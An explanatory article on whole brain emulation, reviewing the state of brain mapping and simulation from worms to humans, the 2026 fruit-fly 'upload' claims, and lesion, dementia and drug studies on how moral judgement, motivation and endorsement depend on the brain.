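# Whether emulated human minds would keep their moral values and could gain large cognitive enhancement

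## What is an emulated human mind, and how close is anyone to making one?

An emulated human mind would be a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. No such model exists. Neuroscientists working towards one call the project whole brain emulation and treat it as a distant engineering goal. Philosophers mostly write about "uploading", the move from a living or preserved brain to such a model, and use it to test theories of consciousness and personal identity. Anyone considering the procedure would also have practical reasons to ask whether the digitised person would keep the same moral values and how much faster or more intelligent that person could become.

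Most current work goes back to a roadmap that University of Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. At that time, biologists had mapped the complete nervous system of only one animal, a worm with about 300 neurons (nerve cells). In 2025, a team of five, with help from dozens of specialists, reviewed what had changed since the roadmap.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

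*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's main distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever internal means. An emulation does this by running the same internal causal process as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. Nobody yet knows what level is needed. It might be enough to copy whole neurons and their connections, or the copy might have to go down to individual molecules.

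Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can pick up the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have written the same pages. The same limit applies to morals. A chatbot trained on the letters of a woman who often wrote about cruelty to animals will repeat her views on that subject, but on a dilemma she never wrote about, it can only offer what someone who writes like her might plausibly think.

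A model of a generic human brain fails in a different way, because it could have the right number of neurons, connected as they usually are in people, without reproducing any particular person's brain. The first connectome (a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses, or contacts, that join them), a worm map from 1986, was generic in this sense because it combined slices from five animals. Worms are similar enough for such a map to be useful, although up to half of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to the next. An emulation of a particular person would have to reproduce the differences between people's brains, because they presumably include whatever makes one person scrupulous and another not.

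The later web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that includes at least 95% of the brain's neurons (the earlier version said 90%), follows an accurate map of the synapses, distinguishes types of cell, treats each neuron as at least a single point that adds up its inputs, and runs on the timescale of the brain's electrical pulses. A "whole brain" model of a human could therefore leave out some four billion neurons. The definition also doesn't require the model to be able to learn. A model that meets it counts as an emulation, but its fidelity, or how closely it matches the original, remains an open question.

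Maximilian Schons, who led the project, gives a longer list of requirements in *Building Brains on a Computer*, his Asimov Press essay for general readers. He adds hormones and similar chemical influences, some cells other than neurons, and the changes in wiring that come with activity. No existing model of any animal has all of these. His longer list is surely the relevant one for a person who is meant to go on living and making moral decisions.

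### Routes from brain to computer

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) sorts the possible procedures by what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, record where the neurons are and how they connect, and load the result into a computer model. Gradual uploading would replace a living person's neurons one at a time. A tiny device would attach to a neuron, learn to predict its behaviour, take its place once the predictions were good enough, and move on to the next, until no biological neurons remained. Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact, but would need a scanner that can follow individual neurons and synapses from outside. Reconstructive uploading would rebuild a mind from records of the person, perhaps long after death, so the problem with the diary applies fully to it.

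Chalmers also distinguishes between activating an emulation immediately after the scan and activating it later. Delayed activation appeals to people who hope to have their brains preserved.

Only destructive uploading has anything close to a working method. All current techniques for mapping synapses require a dead brain cut into thin slices, and hospital scanners used on living people cannot pick out single neurons. Chalmers wrote that no suitable noninvasive technology was on the horizon, and nothing in the 2025 review suggests that this has changed. So for now, the realistic case is that the original brain does not survive the scan, which leaves open whether the person does.

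### What "the same values" and "enhancement" could mean

Suppose a man finds a wallet on a train and judges that it would be wrong to keep it. He is then motivated to hand it in, even though this takes twenty minutes and means giving up the cash. When a friend later laughs at him for it, he thinks it over and stands by what he did. His judgement, motivation and reflective endorsement agree in this case, so it is easy to forget that they are different things.

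The three often don't match. Many people judge that they ought to give more to charity but never do. Someone who grew up with a prejudice may still feel it every day and reject it whenever she stops to think. An emulation could have the same kinds of mismatch. It might answer every question about lost wallets exactly as the man would have done but feel no urge to take one to the lost property office, and a questionnaire would not reveal the loss. A claim that an emulation would "keep its values" therefore needs to specify which of the three it means.

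Speed enhancement would run the same mind faster. This would only give it more time to think, like a chess player who gets an hour for a move instead of a minute. Copies of a plumber could work on two flooded kitchens at once, but they would add hours of work without improving the plumber's skill.

Quality enhancement changes the mind so that it can solve problems it could not have solved before, however long it had. A four-year-old cannot do algebra even with a month to work on it, but the same child can at fourteen because the child's mind has changed. The child's moral outlook will also have changed a good deal over those ten years, which is why quality enhancement threatens a person's values more directly than other kinds of enhancement do.

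### The three capacities, then and now

Building an emulation requires recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and running a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues find large progress in all three since 2008, but also a serious gap in each.

Researchers record neural activity either by inserting electrodes or by breeding animals whose neurons glow when active and filming the neurons through a microscope. Electrodes could follow a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now follow several thousand. Filming once captured a few thousand neurons and now captures about a million in the cortex of a mouse, though at that scale it is too slow to catch single electrical pulses. Across both methods, the rate of data collection has grown about a hundredfold. Nobody has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, even the worm.

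To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Mapping cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in the worm project, at today's prices, and costs around $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images alone would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), or half that according to the web edition.

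The estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain is falling quickly. According to Schons's Asimov Press essay, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, calculated in 2023 that a complete mouse connectome would need $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it would take about $100 million and five years. He bases this on a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that does much of the proofreading. At the same price per neuron, a human connectome would cost roughly $120 billion. This is a projection for work that nobody has done, and human neurons may well cost more to trace because their branches are long and tangled.

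Running the model means giving each neuron an equation and letting signals pass along the map. A single graphics processor can now simulate an insect's nervous system. For mammals, memory and the links between processors become limiting before computing speed does. The shortage of data is a bigger problem, because a wiring map doesn't show how strong each synapse is, among other things. Recordings of activity could help fill that in, but researchers very rarely have a map and recordings from the same animal. For a human, they would have almost no recordings, since electrodes go into human brains only for medical reasons and sample tiny regions.

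### From worm to human

The table gives the position that Zanichelli and colleagues describe for the five species they examined.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten individuals | roughly half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | roughly 80% of the brain |
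| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete brains of a female and a male | most of the brain, without separating every neuron |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons, or 1% |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | very small regions, in patients |

No one has fully emulated the worm yet, even though biologists have had its wiring since 1986. Volunteers in the OpenWorm project have worked since 2011 on a model that can crawl but does not yet reproduce the animal's learning or its full range of behaviour. The best recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body, which wriggles towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. These networks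 could predict the worm's brain activity for about twenty seconds, and the review estimates that predicting nine times as far ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Zebrafish are especially useful for recording brain activity because their larvae are transparent. One team used such recordings to work out a simplified neural circuit, then built a swimming robot around it. The robot can hold its place in a current by sight alone. Another team has released two hours of activity from about 70,000 neurons in a single fish, whose connectome was due to follow. The field lacks this combination of wiring map and activity recordings from one animal. Models still forecast this fish's brain activity poorly beyond the short term.

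Brain emulation is furthest along in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the connectome of a female fly into a running model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron collects input, fires when it reaches a threshold, and resets. All the neurons had the same settings, and the team adjusted only the overall strength of a synapse. They tuned it until activating the fly's sugar sensors drove the neuron that extends its feeding tube at about the right rate. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, most of them about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. That score is impressive for such a crude model, and it is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about simple reflexes.

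The fly model is weaker evidence about copying an individual. Flies court, fight and learn, and even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a preference for turning left. The model leaves out learning, hormones and activity at rest. Shiu's team also had to check it against other flies because the one that supplied the map was dead, so nobody can now test whether the model reproduces that fly's own behavior.

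Work on mouse and human brains has so far covered only fragments. For the mouse, there are models of particular regions, such as a column of the visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. The human fragment in the table contains some 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Their program ran at 1/120 of real-time speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. As Schons points out, they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. By the definitions above, the result is a simulation of a generic human brain.

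### The fly "uploads" of 2026

Headlines in March 2026 suggested something much more advanced. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video on 7 March, describing it as the first multi-behaviour brain upload, and announced the next day that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In the video, a virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean itself, and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

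Eon Systems' engineers described the work more cautiously in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, posted on 10 March 2026. They joined Shiu's brain model (Shiu now works for Eon) to an existing virtual fly body and model of fly vision. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory input to the brain model and reads out a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Those few signals control direction and speed, while separate controllers that had already learned to imitate walking flies move the legs. The engineers set the link between brain signals and movements by hand, and they call the visual input "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The engineers say the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

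Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk. A walking fly body is therefore weak evidence that the model controlling it works like a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research campus in Virginia, who thinks that any random network connected in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. Shiu conceded to the magazine that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The feeding and grooming circuits are based on his tested 2024 model, but adding a body to that model provided no new evidence of its fidelity.

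Brain mapping made progress in 2026. In June *Nature* published a connectome that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Earlier maps had left out how the brain interacts with the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In September Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of the male fly's full central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The 2025 review had already counted this map, using an early release. Two of the scientists involved write in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* that it is the largest brain map so far, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

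Amateurs soon produced demonstrations in which the map appeared to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined them and found that most of those whose code he could trace lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. One had learned a single track of a rhythm game and failed on the others. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) writes, "We have not uploaded flies," and the primary sources support this.

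### When a human emulation might come

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, reported that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish larva in three to eight years, or roughly 2029 to 2034. It said a human emulation was "a few decades away" and warned that one would take something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money. Schons also expects the first human brain on a computer within the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

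These forecasts are not independent. Schons led the 2025 review, and its authors include Anton Arkhipov, the Allen Institute investigator, and Shiu, who declares a financial stake in Eon. They know the work better than almost anyone (the review puts the number of people working directly on brain emulation at under 500), but they also want the field to grow. Eon is even more ambitious and plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That is hard to reconcile with Schons's estimate, itself optimistic, that mapping the mouse's wiring alone would take about five years.

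The worm's history is a reason to be cautious about all these dates. A complete map of its neurons has existed for forty years, but no one has built a convincing emulation. The tools for recording and stimulating those neurons are much newer than the map, so other animals may not take as long. Even so, emulating a human would probably still take a long time after the connectome was finished.

Advanced AI may well arrive before an emulated human mind. Schons took up brain emulation because he hoped that transferring human thought and behaviour into AI models would bring the models closer to human values. He is now less sure of this plan because AI is developing so quickly. Chalmers also assumes that AI will come first when he suggests that people will upload and then enhance themselves to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. Advanced AI could also bring human emulation sooner,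 since software already does most of the tracing that once took people years. It would help less with recordings from living human brains, where the limits are physical and medical.

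## How do moral values depend on the brain and body?

An emulation could keep a person's moral values only if it reproduced whatever in the brain produces them. Most of what neurologists know about this comes from people whose moral judgements or conduct changed after an injury, a disease or a drug. Such cases can show that a moral capacity needs a particular part of the brain, which scans of healthy people can't do because an area may be active during a moral judgement without helping to produce it. These patients are rare, so studies of them are small. Researchers also seldom know how the patients judged or behaved beforehand, so they have to compare them with other people.

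### Judging hard cases

The most studied area is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. It helps to generate emotions, especially social ones such as compassion, shame and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients who had lost tissue there on both sides as adults, four after a burst blood vessel and two after tumour surgery. Their intelligence was broadly normal, but their relatives reported problems at home, and a psychologist rated five of the six as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

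The patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 people with no brain damage answered questions about 50 short scenarios. Some scenarios had no moral content. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, or "personal" ones, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The groups differed only on the personal dilemmas, where the odds that a patient would endorse the harmful act were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. Philosophers call such answers utilitarian because they favour the greatest total benefit.

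Among the personal dilemmas, the groups differed only on the hard ones. Eight of the 21 were easy, meaning that virtually everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. For instance, they all refused to abandon a baby just to escape the burden of caring for it, and so did all six patients. On the other 13, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a number of people, the odds ratios rose to 4.7 and 5.4. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the ordinary rules against hurting people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When the two rules conflict, horror at the act helps most people decide, but these patients feel very little of it.

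Six patients is a small sample, and some of these differences only just reached statistical significance. But the review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two studies by other teams in which patients with this damage were also more likely than other people to endorse harming one person to benefit many. The evidence on brain injuries in general is more mixed. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* mentions studies that found no utilitarian leaning, although the patients gave less mature reasons for their decisions.

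Damage to the same region also changes how people treat intentions. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this damage judge an act mostly by its outcome. If a woman stirs what she believes is poison into a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar, most people would still condemn her. Someone who looks only at the outcome would have little reason to.

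Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, can shift moral judgement the other way. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to patients with such damage. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed stronger emotional arousal during the task. An emulation with a badly copied hippocampus might therefore make different moral judgements from the original person, as well as having a poor memory.

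### Acting on a judgement

*The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts responses to hypothetical dilemmas, where nobody's life or money is at stake, with behaviour in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, even though accepting would leave them better off. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. The same injury can leave someone cold about strangers in a story but quick to take offence in person, so "more utilitarian" describes these patients' answers to one kind of question and is a poor guide to how they behave in everyday life.

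Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) measured motivation more directly in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. They compared 25 patients with this damage, an unusually large group, with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits. The experimenters later converted the credits into money. On half the trials the money went to the participant, and on the other half it went to a stranger whom the participant had met but whose identity they didn't learn.

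The patients worked for themselves as readily as the other two groups did. When the stranger stood to gain, their odds of choosing to work were about a third of the healthy group's and less than a quarter of the other patients'. They also squeezed less hard. General apathy doesn't explain this, because all three groups had similar levels of it. Damage near the midline was associated with less help for the stranger, while damage further to the side was associated with more help than patients with damage elsewhere gave. An emulation with small errors in this region might therefore be either meaner or more generous than the original.

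*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, September 2026) found no clear evidence that people with this damage avoid empathy when they have the choice. The researchers had expected the 13 patients to do so. Across 40 trials, participants could either focus on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. A second version, about imagining someone else's reaction to a picture, also showed no real difference. With only 12 to 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the averages don't lean in the predicted direction.

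The two results are compatible if the patients are still willing to think about other people's feelings but are less often motivated to do anything tiring in response. Such patients would resemble the emulation that answers every question about lost wallets correctly but never hands one in. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments used different patients and different tasks.

### Damage before and after a moral education

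Adults with these injuries had already learned right from wrong when the damage occurred. In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who were injured before they could learn this. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a frontal tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, and both scored normally on intelligence tests. But they lied, stole, assaulted people, neglected their own children, and showed no remorse.

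Both also reasoned badly about moral problems. They mostly considered how to avoid punishment, which is typical of children of about ten. People injured as adults can usually still say what the rules are, and few of those the Iowa team had studied stole or attacked anyone. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites other research with the same pattern, in which earlier brain damage does less harm to general intellect and more to social and moral reasoning.

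One explanation, in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, is that the region helps people learn which emotions belong with which situations, and that distant parts of the brain need it to develop normally. Someone injured as an adult can still draw on decades of experience gained with an intact brain. Two patients aren't enough to establish this, but the explanation fits what neurologists see in adults. It also suggests that moral knowledge someone has already learned doesn't depend entirely on this region.

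This is moderately good news for emulating an adult. If this one region were copied poorly, the emulation would probably resemble someone who injured it as an adult and can still state moral rules well. But it might struggle to learn new moral lessons, and a digital person would presumably face many situations that nobody had prepared it for.

### Crime after brain damage

*Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons to think that moral conduct doesn't depend on a single brain region. If so, an emulation project couldn't preserve it just by taking special care over one region. The researchers searched the medical literature for people whose criminal behaviour was linked in time to a brain lesion (an area of damage), and found 17. Twelve had committed violent crimes. In 15 cases the records showed no crime before the lesion, and in the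 other two the criminal behaviour stopped after doctors treated the lesion.

The lesions were in many places, including the frontal lobes, the temporal lobes at the sides of the brain, and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. At least seven did not reach the ventromedial area. Darby and colleagues traced each lesion onto a standard brain, then used recordings from healthy people at rest to find which other areas usually become active or quiet in step with the damaged spot. All 17 sites were linked in this way to the same areas at the base of the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. This shared network overlapped with areas that are active when people make moral decisions, weigh values or work out what others are thinking, but not with areas tied to empathy or self-control. Another 23 cases, in which the timing of the crimes was less clear, gave nearly the same result.

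The method, lesion network mapping, has since been criticized. According to VU Amsterdam, his university, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in January 2026 that it yields almost identical networks for very different disorders. They think this is unavoidable because every network comes from the same standard map of connections. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who co-wrote the crime study, say researchers can deal with the overlap by checking each network against lesions that cause other conditions. Van den Heuvel disagrees that this solves the problem.

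Darby and colleagues did make such a check, against 63 lesions that had caused four other syndromes. This makes their result stronger than an overlap alone, but whether it holds depends on an unresolved dispute about the method. A separate analysis of the same 17 lesions, *The origins of evil*, used recordings of people performing tasks instead of resting and found only weak overlap between the individual networks, 29.4% at most. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, examined 61 lesions that preceded new aggression and found two networks, one tied to motivation and the other to loss of restraint. Their study gives a network view only limited independent support, because 29 of their patients had also appeared in the crime study and they used the same disputed method.

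Published cases also exaggerate how often brain damage leads to crime. According to an expert reaction from the Science Media Centre, doctors tend to write up patients with lesions who turned to crime, but not the many others who did nothing unusual. In *Vanderbilt Health's Network mapping provides insights into moral decision making*, Darby estimates that only 10 to 15 percent of people with a frontal lobe injury will commit a crime.

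The connections between brain regions also seem to matter. *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study which found that people who turned to crime after a brain lesion were more likely to have damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the frontal and temporal lobes. The link was strongest for violent crimes. An emulation that copied both lobes accurately could still have impaired moral behaviour if it copied the connection between them inaccurately.

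Some of the brain differences that affect moral conduct may be much smaller than a lesion. *University of Iowa's UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* quotes the neurologist Daniel Tranel as saying that a typical psychopath's brain looks "entirely normal" on a hospital scan. Comparisons between groups show some shrinkage in psychopaths, in roughly the regions that Darby's team identified. But if an individual psychopath's scan looks normal, much of what sets that person's conduct apart may lie in detail too fine for the scanner to detect.

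Criminal records don't show which part of a person's values has changed. Someone may steal because he no longer thinks it wrong, because he knows it is wrong and doesn't care, or because he can't resist and feels terrible afterwards. In the two people whose criminal behaviour stopped after treatment, the earlier values had probably survived throughout but had stopped controlling what they did.

### What dementia takes away

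Frontotemporal dementia is a progressive disease of the frontal and temporal lobes. Its behavioural form changes conduct and personality early and leaves memory relatively intact. Gligorov and Langston (2021), in *Do You Remember Who You Are?*, list six symptoms, at least three of which are required for a diagnosis: loss of restraint, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, compulsive or ritual behaviour, changes in eating, and trouble with planning. Patients may also change their political and religious beliefs, take up strange interests, or show less affection for their families. Some steal, assault people, or drive away after hitting someone with a car. Darby estimates that 40 to 60 percent of patients with frontotemporal dementia commit a crime during the illness, often a nonviolent one.

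Most patients have very little insight into these changes. This bears on reflective endorsement, which the lesion experiments hardly address. Someone who snaps at his wife and regrets it an hour later still has the value he failed to act on, and the regret gives him a reason to do better. A patient who sees nothing odd in his behaviour has lost that means of correction. An emulation with a similar fault would sincerely report that its values had not changed.

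Gligorov and Langston discuss a rabbi who develops the disease and begins to ask for shellfish, which his religion forbids. He might no longer believe in the rule, or he might believe in it but no longer care. Or he might still care about it but be unable to control a new appetite. Because the request would sound the same in each case, a doctor or relative would have to find out whether he still thought the rule applied to him and how he felt after breaking it, but poor insight makes his answers hard to trust.

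Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, attacks memory first and usually changes personality less. In one study that Gligorov and Langston describe, even people with advanced Alzheimer's rated statements about themselves, such as "I'm an honest person", much the same way when researchers tested them again two weeks later. On average, they thought they were 14 years younger than they were. People's picture of their own character can evidently outlast much of their memory for events, although rating themselves as honest doesn't prove that they are. Relatives more often say that a patient has become a stranger in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's.

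### Bodily reactions, alcohol and drugs

The ventromedial area sends signals to deeper parts of the brain that produce the bodily responses of an emotion. One such response is a slight increase in sweat, which researchers measure by passing a weak current across the skin. All six of Koenigs's patients had reduced skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma were less willing to endorse harm for the greater good. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before endorsing such harm.

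A bodily jolt may warn people away from harmful acts, or it may be a side effect of a reaction inside the brain. If it is a side effect, a person could lose it without judging any differently. The skin measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the difference affects whether an emulation would need a simulated body.

Heavy drinking is associated with similar shifts in judgement. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012) gave 50 dilemmas to 20 people with alcohol dependence and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. The people with alcohol dependence made more utilitarian judgements. This comparison can't show whether alcohol caused the difference, because they may have judged this way before they ever drank.

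*When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* studied people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. The patients judged the acts in moral dilemmas to be less wrong than healthy people did. But those who reported more delinquency before the illness showed less mature moral reasoning after it. Some of what looks like damage may therefore be character that predates the disease.

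Drug experiments can separate a drug's effects from existing differences in character because researchers decide who gets the drug. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. The volunteers became more likely to judge that harming one person to save several was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Ventromedial damage shifts people in the opposite direction on both tasks. *The origins of evil* also found that its crime-related network resembled brain maps of one type of serotonin receptor and of the protein that citalopram blocks, though this resemblance is only suggestive.

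In a 2015 experiment, Crockett's team offered volunteers money for electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Most people want more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to inflict shocks on anyone. Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, another messenger, reduced their extra concern for the stranger.

The drug probably changed how strongly these volunteers reacted, rather than their moral values. A lasting change in values persists after sleep and across moods, and the person will usually defend it. The volunteers' reluctance to cause harm presumably returned to its usual level as the drug wore off. Hormones, stress and lack of sleep may cause similar temporary shifts, since they also affect how strongly people react. For example, a nurse who is short with a patient when tired still has the same values as when rested.

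An emulation, though, could be permanently stuck in a state that the original person experienced only occasionally. A volunteer's liver clears the citalopram within days, but if an emulation ran with its serotonin settings slightly wrong, nothing would clear the error. Even if its wiring were perfect, its reluctance to hurt people could be too weak or too strong.

### What is robust and what shifts easily

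Knowledge of moral rules seems to be the most robust part of an adult's values. People keep it after brain injuries that greatly change their behavior, probably because many parts of the brain contribute to it. Judgments about clear cases are robust too. All six patients, for example, refused to abandon the baby. An emulation with moderate errors would very likely know that theft is wrong and say so when asked.

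The strength of a moral reaction is much easier to shift. Small changes in brain chemistry alter how reluctant people are to cause harm, and damage to a few cubic centimetres of brain tissue alters how hard they will work for a stranger. This strength matters most when a moral rule conflicts with another rule or with the person's own comfort. A slightly faulty emulation could therefore seem like the original in ordinary conversation but behave differently when a friend needed help moving house or when a lie would save it trouble.

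Reflective endorsement is the hardest of the three to link to the brain or body, because researchers record an answer or a choice and rarely ask whether the person stands by it a week later. Frontotemporal dementia suggests that people can lose the ability to notice a change in themselves while their memory remains fairly good. Most patients have no earlier test results for comparison, but someone who planned to be emulated could provide them. They could take the same dilemmas and effort tests many times before the scan, both rested and exhausted, and record which answers they later disowned. Without a record of how much the original person varied from day to day, nobody could tell whether an emulation's unusual answer was a copying fault or normal variation.

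## Would a scan and a simulation capture a person's values?

The simple argument that a copied brain would keep its owner's moral values has two premises. The effects of injuries, dementia and drugs suggest that a person's values depend on how the brain is organised. A perfect emulation would, by definition, have the same organisation. It would therefore have the same values, or at least everything in the brain that produces them.

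The argument that a perfect copy would keep a person's values is hard to fault, if one sets aside whether a computer would have to be conscious to value anything. But nobody is likely to make a perfect copy. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that a model of a brain, like a model of the weather, cannot include every detail. Engineers will measure some features, estimate others and ignore the rest, and a person's values may depend on something they ignored.

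### Stopping and restarting a brain

A scan could not capture a person's values if they existed only in the brain's ongoing electrical activity, because that activity ends before anyone can slice the tissue. Evidence from surgery suggests that values can survive this loss of activity. For some operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity stops. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, and some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept their memories and personalities. Personality is not the same as values, but families would presumably notice if patients regularly lost their concern for others.

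There is similar but thinner evidence from worms, which still showed a learned behaviour after scientists froze and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by a scientist who ran the experiment, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated it.

These cases support the first premise only if "organisation" is understood broadly. A patient who wakes from surgery still has the molecules of her brain roughly where they were. Her recovery is good evidence that a motionless brain contains what is needed, but it doesn't show that a map of the brain's wiring would contain it too.

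### What a wiring map leaves out

Making an emulation takes two kinds of knowledge, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous djbinder, calls scanning and functionalization. Scanning reads the state of one particular brain, including which neurons connect and how strongly. Functionalization means working out the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. The author doubts that emulation will be much use for AI safety, and reports using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for rough estimates and for writing. The post's figures need some caution, but its account of what is missing largely agrees with the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, on which it relies.

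The electron microscope images behind a wiring map record shapes but very little chemistry. They mostly don't show which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are on the receiving neuron, or how many channels of each kind let electric charge in and out of the cell. Receptors are proteins that respond to a transmitter, and their type helps determine how strong the response is and how long it lasts, but different types look the same under the microscope. A map could show that a neuron in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contacts one in the amygdala without showing how strongly the second neuron responds.

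A second gap is neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond. The same wiring can behave differently depending on their levels, as when the volunteers who took citalopram became more reluctant to inflict harm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can track neuromodulators only sparsely and that most brain models still omit them.

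A scan might also miss gene activity. Neurons all carry much the same genes, but Linssen and Koene explain that brain activity switches genes on and off, which leads neurons to grow new synapses, remove unused ones and move their receptors. Two neurons with the same shape and connections could therefore respond differently to the same experience.

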